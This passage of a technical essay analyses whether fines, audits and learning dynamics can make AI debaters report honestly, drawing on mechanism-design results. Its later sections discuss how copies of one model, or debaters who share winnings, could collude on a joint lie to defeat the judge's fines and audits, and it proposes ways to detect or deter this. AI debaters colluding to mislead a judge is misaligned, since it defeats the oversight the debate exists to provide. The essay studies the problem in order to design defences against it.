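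This doesn't rule out dominated strategies. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) gives a counterexample with two sellers who share a fixed market. Each sells to half the customers when their prices are equal, but if one charges 1 more than the other, its share falls to 27 per cent. Costs are zero and the competitive price is 2.

Suppose both sellers charge 3 in ten periods out of eleven and 30 in the other. Each earns 2.73 per period on average, more than the 2.34 it would have earned by charging the best fixed price against this pattern, which is about 26.5. So neither seller has any regret, yet on a fine grid of possible prices, iterated elimination removes both 3 and 30 and leaves only prices close to 2.

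Nisan and Zerah therefore turn to *domination-avoiding* learners, which almost stop using any action that some other action has beaten in nearly every round so far. They prove that if all the players in a finite game learn this way, the share of rounds in which anyone plays an iteratively dominated action tends to zero. Many standard algorithms are domination-avoiding, including multiplicative weights and *fictitious play*, in which each player gives the best reply to the opponents' past choices. The theorem covers the red-blue game, because changing the first red to blue always gives a better sequence.

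The proof follows the rounds of elimination. Ann and Ben each try starting with red, find that it nearly always earns less than starting with blue, and stop. Red on the second piece then earns less in nearly every game, so they drop that too.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) argues that an agent that observes only its own reward can discover the first round of elimination from that reward, but has to reason about the other agent to discover the second. This holds as long as the other agent keeps playing its dominated actions. If both agents are learning, the first agent's rewards change when the other drops those actions, and it can then discover the second round from its rewards too.

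The theorem doesn't cover learners that accept a lower reward now for a higher one later, and it doesn't quantify how long the elimination takes.

### How past rewards slow learning down

AI agents can take an enormous amount of time to reach the strategies that survive elimination. Wu and colleagues study a game they call *diamond in the rough*, in which Ann and Ben each choose a number from 1 to K. Each earns the number they choose, except that Ann instead loses c if her number is more than 1 above Ben's, and Ben instead loses c if his is above Ann's. Before Wu and colleagues scale them to lie between −1 and 1, the payoffs for K = 3 are as follows, with Ann's first.

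| | Ben: 1 | Ben: 2 | Ben: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: 1** | 1, 1 | 1, −c | 1, −c |
| **Ann: 2** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, −c |
| **Ann: 3** | −c, 1 | 3, 2 | 3, 3 |

Ann's 2 dominates her 1. Once she drops 1, Ben's 2 dominates his 1. Then Ann drops 2, and finally Ben drops 2. In general, it takes 2K − 2 eliminations to reach the only equilibrium, in which both choose K and earn the most they can.

Wu and colleagues consider *dual averaging*, a family of algorithms that keep a running score of past rewards for each action and turn the scores into probabilities. The learning rate, which sets the weight of each new reward, may stay constant or fall over time. They prove that if K is at least 3 and c is at least 3K², with probability at least 1/4 one of the two learners gives the equilibrium action zero probability in every round up to round 3^(K−2). For K = 20, that is about 387 million rounds in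 a game with only 38 eliminations. The result holds even if each learner sees what every action would have earned.

The delay comes from rewards that the learners collected when their opponents behaved differently. Suppose that c is 10, that each learner picks the action with the highest total so far, and that Ann chooses 1 for the first 100 rounds. In each of those rounds, Ben would have earned 1 by choosing 1 and lost 10 by choosing 2, so his total for 2 falls 1,100 points behind his total for 1. When Ann switches to 2, choosing 2 becomes better for Ben, but only by 1 point a round, so he needs another 1,100 rounds to switch.

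By then 1,200 rounds have passed, and Ben has chosen 1 in all of them. Ann's 3 would have lost 10 each time while her 2 earned 2, so her 3 is now 14,400 points behind and also catches up by 1 point a round. She moves only after 15,600 rounds in total. Each elimination multiplies the time that has already passed, so the total grows exponentially with the number of eliminations.

A stronger kind of no-regret learning doesn't prevent this. *Swap regret* also counts what a learner could have gained by replacing one action with another each time it played the first. If every player's swap regret vanishes, play approaches a *correlated equilibrium*, a pattern of joint play in which no player gains by departing from the action the pattern assigns them. But Wu and colleagues show that with K = c = 10, play can come so close to a correlated equilibrium that no player could gain more than a billionth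 in payoff by departing, yet never include the actual equilibrium. In their simulations, no-swap-regret learners were still stuck on the first few numbers after 100 million rounds.

### Forgetting the past

Wu and colleagues solve the problem with an algorithm, Exp3-DH, that gives old rewards less weight. In each round, it shrinks all the accumulated scores a little before adding the new reward. At round t, a reward from round τ counts for (τ/t)^β as much as a new one. With β = 9, a reward from round t/2 counts for 1/512 as much.

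In their proof, each further elimination multiplies the time so far by roughly (1 + 8/Δ)^(1/(1+β)), where Δ is the smallest gap in reward between a deleted action and the strategy that beats it. If Δ is 0.1 and there are 38 eliminations, the factor is close to 81 with hardly any discounting. With heavier discounting, at β = 38, it is about 1.12, so all 38 eliminations take about 65 times as long as the first. Heavier discounting slows the first elimination, but the total time is now polynomial.

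### The same delay in the red-blue game

The red-blue game has a similar structure, since Ann's best reply is to switch to red one piece later than Ben. If she switches later than that, she loses matches on red. But Wu and colleagues haven't proved their exponential bound for this game. Their theorem requires the loss from going too far to be at least 3K² times the gain from the right step. With six pieces and a fine of 90, a player gains 10 points from the right step and loses only 80 by playing one blue too many.

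We can still work out what one simple learner would do. Suppose Ann and Ben both begin with all red, and each then submits the sequence that would have earned the most against all of the other's past games. As long as Ben has switched after at most k blues, a sequence with k + 2 blues earns Ann 80 fewer points per game than one with k + 1. Once he moves to k + 1 blues, the sequence with k + 2 earns her 10 more points per game than the one with k + 1. She therefore needs 8 new games to make up for each earlier one, so each step multiplies the total number of games by nine.

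| Fine | Pieces | Games before both first choose all-blue |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 6 | 66,430 |
| 90 | 12 | 971 |
| 50 | 12 | about 61 million |

More pieces help here, up to a limit, because each piece is then worth less and more of the fine is left over as a gain. For a fine F and T pieces, each step multiplies the total by F/(F − 480/T). As T grows, the product of these factors falls towards e^(480/F), which is about 200 for a fine of 90 and more than 10^41 for a fine of 5. So for this learner, a designer can't make up for a very small fine by adding pieces.

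Players who looked only at the previous game would reach all-blue in game 7 with six pieces and in game 13 with twelve. The slow learner takes longer because it still gives weight to old results, which suggests that a trainer should discount them quickly.

### Small fines and noisy rewards

But a trainer can't let them fade too quickly, because a learner gets very little information from one episode. Suppose two messages differ by d in average reward, and the reward from a single episode has a standard deviation of s. If the learner tries each message n times, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of s√(2/n). The true gap is twice this standard deviation when n is 8(s/d)².

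If winning a debate is worth 1 and each side wins half the time, s is 0.5. Detecting a gap of 0.01, like the one between the fine and the value of a piece in the fifty-piece scheme, then takes 20,000 episodes per message, and detecting a gap of 0.001 takes 2 million.

The gap in favour of blue on each step towards all-blue is F − 480/T, which is always smaller than the fine. If the designer divides both the fine and the value of each piece by ten, the gap also shrinks to a tenth of its size. Each comparison then takes 100 times as many episodes, and there are ten times as many pieces. An agent that learns the pieces one at a time therefore needs about 1,000 times as much training.

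The best general guarantee has the same dependence on the gap. *Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2022) gives a method that starts from any combination of actions. Each player in turn tries all their actions repeatedly while the others keep theirs fixed, and then every player switches to the action with their best average result. This works because a best reply to actions that survive a given number of rounds of elimination must itself survive one more. With N players, A actions each and L rounds, the method needs on the order of LNA/Δ² trials, ignoring logarithms. The number of trials grows in proportion to the number of rounds rather than exponentially, but small gaps still require many trials.

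Someone training debaters could use this method, because she controls both and can freeze one while the other learns. But she couldn't try every message, because 100 pieces allow about 10^30 sequences of red and blue. The learner has to generalize from the sequences it tries to the others.

The trainer can also reduce the noise by calculating the average over all the pieces instead of drawing one and rewarding the resulting verdict. She can compare two messages against the same opposing messages, so that the opponent's variation cancels out. Neither change removes the judge's errors in an audit.

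### A mechanism designed for learners

Many simple learning rules lead to correlated equilibria, so Banerjee and colleagues looked for a mechanism in which every correlated equilibrium gives the desired outcome. They prove that one exists exactly when the social choice function satisfies Maskin's monotonicity condition.

As in Chen and colleagues' mechanism, one agent's report of their own preferences can challenge another agent's account of the state. Here each agent reports the state twice, and one agent's first report can challenge another's second. If an agent's second report is challenged this way, they pay a fine larger than anything they could gain from the outcome.

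The designer picks the two agents at random and may pick the same one twice, so an agent's two reports may conflict. To handle this case, the designer uses a tiny fine to make the other agents describe that agent's preferences correctly, and imposes a large fine on the agent if those descriptions contradict its second report. Nobody pays a fine if everyone is honest.

Banerjee and colleagues tested the mechanism in a simulated sale with one buyer and one seller. The buyer valued the good at 12 and the seller's cost was 8, but the designer didn't know this. Both agents began by choosing messages at random and then used *regret matching*, which plays each message with a probability proportional to how much the agent regrets not having used it before. They compared three mechanisms:

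| Mechanism | Iterations to reach truthful play |
|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues' mechanism | about 200 |
| Chen and colleagues' mechanism for Nash equilibrium | 2,500 or more |
| The same mechanism with dictator lotteries always possible | about 5,000 |

Like the 1992 design, the third mechanism accepts a small chance of a wrong outcome. But it has none of that design's small pieces, and its fines are large, so the simulations don't measure how long a chain of small fines would take. Banerjee and colleagues conjecture that the 1992 mechanism would be even slower, because its agents have many more messages to choose from.

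If iterated elimination leaves only one combination of messages, that combination is also the only correlated equilibrium. Regret matching would therefore lead to truthful play in the 1992 mechanism too, given enough time. The new mechanism is faster, but it requires a designer who can threaten large fines. A single state and two agents are too few to show how much faster it would be in general.

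### Training large models

Developers usually train language models in debate with some form of *policy gradient*, which makes outputs more likely if they earn more reward than average and less likely if they earn less. None of the theorems above covers this kind of training in a large network. They apply to learners that keep a separate score or probability for each action on a fixed list, whereas a change to a network's weights affects many outputs at once.

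This could save many rounds of elimination, because a model that learns to be honest on the first few pieces may become honest on all of them. But it could also stop the elimination from starting. The small fine was designed for small departures, such as a single blue followed by red, and it works only if the model tries them. A model that always gives the same answer on every piece compares only all-red and all-blue, and all-red is far better against an opponent who chooses all red.

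Exploration matters for the same reason. A policy gradient learns from the outputs the model produces, so a message with a probability of one in a million has almost no influence on training. Exp3-DH avoids this problem by choosing an action completely at random in a slowly shrinking share of rounds. A trainer could do something similar by occasionally changing one piece of a debater's message.

Policy-gradient methods usually learn from recent batches of data, which may protect them from the delay that Wu and colleagues describe. But the model's weights still carry the effects of earlier training, and an output that training has made very unlikely can take a long time to become likely again.

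Trainers also often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, and this can cancel out a small fine. Suppose the trainer maximises the reward minus b times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved. At the optimum, a gap of d in reward multiplies the odds of the better message by e^(d/b). If b is 0.1 and d is 0.01, the odds rise by only about 10 per cent, however long the training lasts. To multiply them by 100, the trainer would have to reduce b to about 0.002 or make the gap about 46 times as large.

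How the agents behave when training begins may matter more than any of this. In the red-blue game with six pieces and a fine of 90, each step towards all-blue gains a player 10 points, but a player who leaves all-blue by choosing red on the last piece loses 130. So small fines give a much stronger signal to agents that already behave as the designer wants. If debaters are mostly honest at the start, the fines only need to keep them honest, and the learner doesn't have to work through the long chain of eliminations.

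## What the agents must know about one another, and what collusion does

An agent that becomes honest through training doesn't need to know anything about the other agents, but one that reasons its way to honesty needs to know a great deal about them. In the illustration with fifty pieces, the agent needs no opinion about the others in the first of the 51 rounds of elimination. Each later round adds a level of knowing what the others know, so completing all the rounds takes 50 levels.

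Common knowledge would mean infinitely many levels, but Kunimoto shows that a finite mechanism needs only as many levels as its elimination has rounds. With fewer levels than rounds, the designer still gets part of the result. With ten levels, Ann, Ben and Cara would be honest on the first ten pieces, and the judge would have a 20 per cent chance of drawing one of those pieces.

A judge can make the rules common knowledge by announcing them to everybody at once, but she can't do the same for an agent's hidden stake in the verdict. However, the agents don't need to know one another's exact stakes. The fine of 0.03 exceeds the value of a piece as long as nobody's stake is above 1.5, so it is enough for this limit to be common knowledge.

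### How much doubt the argument can bear

Suppose Ann and Ben play the red-blue game with six pieces and a fine of 90. Ann has already decided on blue for the first few pieces and is considering the next one, but she thinks there is a probability q that Ben chose red earlier. If he didn't, choosing blue again gains her at least 10 points. If he did, he will pay the fine whatever she does, and choosing blue again could make her miss a match on red worth 80 points. She should still choose blue if q is less than one ninth.

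This limit applies to the total chance that Ben has already departed. If everybody accepts that one player in ten doesn't reason at all and the rest do, the argument still works for the players who reason, through to the last piece, because the same 10 per cent doubt applies at every step. But if Ann thinks that some players drop out at each step, the doubts add up. With six pieces, she can allow for a little over 2 per cent dropping out at each step. With 100 pieces and a fine of 5, the limit on the total falls to 4 per cent, or only about 0.04 per cent at each step.

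Agents may also doubt what the others know. Kunimoto proves that, with three or more agents, any goal remains virtually implementable even if the agents are only almost certain of the state. Each deletion relies on a strict inequality, and a finite game has finitely many of these, so there is a smallest margin by which one message beats another. A small enough doubt can't reverse any of the comparisons. Weak dominance lacks this margin, which is why the exact mechanism of 1994 is fragile. Kunimoto's result doesn't require the agents to start from the same beliefs, which is useful if they come from different developers.

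But the theorem starts with a fixed mechanism and then establishes how much doubt that mechanism can tolerate. Smaller fines reduce the margins. Suppose that the claim in the fifty-piece scheme is true and Ann wants the verdict "false". She thinks Ben may have misread the claim, in which case he will sincerely report "false" throughout.

- If Ben has read it correctly, lying on every piece costs Ann 0.035 in fines and charges and gains her nothing.
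- If he has misread it, lying gives the two of them a majority, which is worth 1 to her. It also saves her 0.035, because the judge compares her reports with Ben's false base report.

Lying throughout is therefore better for Ann than honesty once she puts the chance of a misreading above about 3.3 per cent. The guarantee may fail at a lower chance than that, since some steps of the proof rely only on the charge of 0.0001. If the fine and charges together were a tenth as large, a 0.35 per cent chance of a misreading would make lying worthwhile.

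### Why taking turns is more fragile

In a sequential mechanism, even a very small doubt can stop agents from playing honestly. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues show this in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (2012) with a buyer and a seller who trade a good worth either 14 or 10 to the buyer. He is supposed to pay exactly what it is worth to him.

1. The buyer says "high" and pays 14, or says "low".
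2. If he says "low", the seller can accept a price of 10 or challenge him.
3. If she challenges, he pays a fine of 9 and can then buy the good for 6. If he buys it, she receives both the 9 and the 6. If he refuses, she pays 9 as well, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

If both know the value, the buyer has no reason to lie. When the good is worth 14 and he says "low", the seller challenges him, because the buyer will then prefer a surplus of 8 from buying to an average of 7 from the coin toss. The buyer loses 1 overall. When the good is worth 10, he would refuse to buy after a challenge, so the seller doesn't challenge an honest "low".

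Now suppose that the two values are equally likely and that each party can misread the good, the seller about once in 100 times and the buyer once in 10,000. If the seller sees a good worth 14, she is about 99 per cent sure of its value. But if she expects the buyer to be honest and he says "low", she concludes that he saw a low value. Since he makes far fewer mistakes than she does, she is now 99.5 per cent sure that the good is worth 10, and she accepts his price. The buyer can foresee this, so he says "low" even when he sees a high value, and saves 4.

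The same problem arises however small the errors are, as long as the buyer's remain much rarer than the seller's. Aghion and colleagues prove that no equilibrium is close to honest play, even with random strategies. With a different pattern of small errors, there is an equilibrium in which the buyer always says "low" and the seller never challenges him. Aghion and colleagues also prove that if any finite sequential mechanism implements a goal that fails Maskin's monotonicity condition, some arbitrarily small uncertainty about the state creates a bad equilibrium.

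The doubt grows because the seller sees the buyer's announcement before she acts. In the 1992 mechanism the agents report simultaneously, so no report can turn a 1 per cent doubt into near certainty. Debaters usually see each other's arguments, so to keep the protection of simultaneous reports, a judge would have to collect the base reports and the reports on each piece before the debate starts.

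### When agents know different things

So far, all the agents have known the state or been almost sure of it. If each has different private information, Abreu and Matsushima's result applies to fewer goals. Kunimoto and Serrano set out two conditions that a goal must meet. The first is incentive compatibility, which means that no agent can gain by lying when the others tell the truth. The second is *measurability*, which means that the goal gives the same outcome for two possible versions of an agent if no finite mechanism could distinguish them. When agents can be fined individually, these conditions are also sufficient.

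Economists call these versions an agent's *types*, each with its own information and preferences. To test measurability, we first separate an agent's types if they rank lotteries over the outcomes differently. We then let the outcomes depend on what the first step revealed about the other agents, and separate any further types that rank the resulting prospects differently. We repeat this until no more types can be separated. Measurability comes from an unpublished 1992 paper by Abreu and Matsushima. *Strategic Distinguishability*, by Bergemann, Morris and Takahashi, describes it as a test of whether two types can be distinguished by their strategic behaviour.

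Kunimoto and Serrano's example of three agents with identical preferences shows how the test can fail while there are only two options. As before, each signal points to *b* with probability 99 per cent, and everybody wants the option that most signals point to. Before the agents share what they know, the options have these expected values:

| Ann's signal | Value of *a* | Value of *b* |
|---|---|---|
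| Points to *a* | 0.0199 | 0.9801 |
| Points to *b* | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |

Ann prefers *b* whichever signal she has, because the other two signals almost certainly point to it. Since there are only two options, both of her types rank every lottery by its chance of producing *b*. The first step therefore doesn't distinguish any types, so it provides no new information for the second.

Suppose the designer wants the option that most signals point to. Every agent wants this too, and honest reporting would achieve it. Yet no finite mechanism can implement it by iterated elimination, even approximately. If Ann expects the others to ignore their signals, she will choose whatever message makes *b* most likely, whichever signal she has. The others can reason the same way about her, so messages that ignore the signals survive every round of elimination.

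A worthless third option, *c*, would separate the types. Ann could then choose between *a* for certain and a lottery that gives *b* 1 per cent of the time and *c* otherwise. If her signal points to *a*, she takes *a*, which is worth 0.0199 to her, compared with 0.0098 for the lottery. If it points to *b*, she takes the lottery, which is worth about 0.01, compared with 0.0001 for *a*. In much the same way, an audit separates the types of a debater that only wants to win.

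Some goals can be achieved in equilibrium but not through iterated elimination. *Virtual Bayesian Implementation* (Duggan 1997) gives an example of a goal that a mechanism can implement exactly in Bayesian equilibrium, but that no mechanism can implement even approximately in iteratively undominated strategies. Bayesian equilibrium is the version of Nash equilibrium for agents with private information. With two options, the majority goal above can also be implemented in Bayesian equilibrium, at least approximately. However, Serrano and Vohra show that reaching the additional goals requires mechanisms in which best replies may not exist, such as integer games. A designer who rejects such mechanisms therefore gains nothing here by relying on equilibrium instead of iterated elimination.

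The designer may also be unsure what the agents believe about one another. Earlier work by Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris required a mechanism to succeed whatever those beliefs were, but in most environments only constant goals meet that requirement. *Robust Virtual Implementation with Incomplete Information* (Artemov, Kunimoto and Serrano, 2007) assumes that the probabilities agents assign to one another's types come from a known finite list, and lets agents report them. It doesn't restrict what agents believe about each other's beliefs. With at least three outcomes, a designer in almost every environment can then virtually implement any goal that is incentive compatible for all the beliefs on the list.

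### When agents depart together

None of these results protects the designer from agents who can commit to acting together. In the red-blue game with six pieces, if both players choose all red, each still earns 390 points after the fine of 90, compared with 240 if both choose all blue. If Ann and Ben can bind themselves to all red, they will do so and accept the fine.

A fine of more than 240 would remove this temptation unless Ann and Ben can share their winnings. If they can, Ann could start with red and pay the fine while Ben starts with blue, and both could then choose red. They would lose one match but pay only one fine. The table shows the fine needed in each case.

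| What the fine has to prevent | 6 pieces | 100 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Red by players who choose independently | more than 80 | more than 4.8 |
| All red by a pair that can commit to it | more than 240 | more than 240 |
| Any joint departure by a pair that shares its winnings | more than 320 | more than 470 |

With many pieces, the fine needed to prevent every joint departure is almost 480, the fine that would make the chain unnecessary. The audit scheme has the same problem. If Ann, Ben and Cara all want the same false verdict, they can lie together in their base reports and on every piece. Their reports then agree, so nobody pays a fine or charge. Each gains 1 from the verdict and loses only 0.003 on average from the audits. To deter them, the judge would have to raise the payment for matching an audit from 0.1 to more than 33, roughly what she would need without the pieces.

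Debaters with opposed interests are safer from collusion, because fines paid to neither debater can only reduce their total reward, so they cannot both gain by deviating together. This holds only if the debaters share no aim outside the game and cannot compensate each other for a lost debate.

The designer may also be tempted to break her own rules. When a dictator lottery requires the editor to print nothing, even though everybody knows the claim is false, she and the reporters would all rather print "false". Aghion and colleagues point out that virtual implementation assumes she can commit to such outcomes in advance. If the reporters expect her to give in, they no longer gain anything from an honest base report.

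### Copies of one model

A dominance argument compares Ann's options while holding Ben's choice fixed. This is reasonable if her choice has no influence on his. But if they are copies of the same model with the same instructions, the reasoning that leads her to a sequence will probably lead him to the same one, so it is less clear what she should do.

Suppose Ann thinks that, whatever sequence she submits, Ben will match it with probability r and otherwise submit all blue. Submitting all blue then earns her 240 for certain. Submitting all red earns her 390 if he matches it and costs her 90 if he doesn't, so it is better on average if r is above 69 per cent. With 100 pieces and a fine of 5, this threshold falls to 51 per cent.

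This calculation treats Ann's choice as evidence about Ben's, an approach called *evidential decision theory*. *Causal decision theory* counts only the effects of her choice, so it recommends one more blue whatever she believes about Ben. Philosophers disagree about which is right, and a designer can't assume that a model follows either one consistently.

If Ann and Ben are copies of each other, they can also reach the required levels of knowledge more easily, because Ann can learn how Ben reasons by examining her own reasoning. But the same similarity makes their choices correlated.

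Copies may even share an aim and not care which of them pays a fine. They are then like the reporters with a common purse, and the designer's goal has to meet Kunimoto and Serrano's condition of restricted deception-proofness.

Collusion can also come from how the trainer uses the rewards. Suppose one network plays both Ann and Ben. If the trainer credits each player's output with that player's own reward, a player still gains 10 points from an extra blue when both would otherwise choose red. But if she credits both outputs with the pair's total reward, training favours all red. The same happens if she keeps the version of the network that scores best against itself, since all red scores 390 and all blue scores 240. In a zero-sum debate, the total is the same for every version, so this kind of selection can't favour collusion.

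The Prisoner's Dilemma results in *GT-HARMBENCH* give indirect evidence about how language models would behave. Two models that cooperate as readily as Claude 4.5 Opus did there could end up at all red without any agreement. However, the cooperation rate doesn't show whether a model expects its partner to match it or cares about the partner's payoff. A researcher could test this by keeping the payoffs fixed and telling the model it is playing against a copy, a different model or a simple program. If it chose red more often with a copy than with the others, that would suggest it expects the copy to match its choice.

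Collusion is less of a worry in theory when agents learn separately. Nisan and Zerah's theorem implies that domination-avoiding learners would abandon red even though both would earn more by sticking with it, as long as neither gives up reward now to keep the other cooperating later.

### Making joint departures harder

Using different models should lower the chance that the debaters choose alike, but models trained on similar data may still reason alike. With a fine of 5, an evidential reasoner would find all red attractive even if the probability of matching were only slightly above one half. Before pairing two models, the designer could measure how often they make the same choice in comparable games.

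She could also reward agents for exposing each other. Suppose that, in the six-piece game, she gives 60 points to the player whose first red comes later, or who never chooses red when the other does. If both players plan to choose all red, either can now gain 70 points instead of 10 by starting with blue. This makes an agreement harder to keep if each player wants to maximise their own score.

The reward has little effect on exact copies, because if one adds a blue, so does the other, and neither exposes anyone. It helps a pair that shares its winnings. One can take the fine while the other collects the reward, which cuts their net loss from 90 to 30. If the reward were larger than the fine, they could profit by staging exposures.

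Audits can catch a lie even if no agent is willing to expose it, so they are a better defence against collusion between copies. But the payments tied to an audit would have to exceed what the whole group gains from lying, and the auditor can't be another copy.
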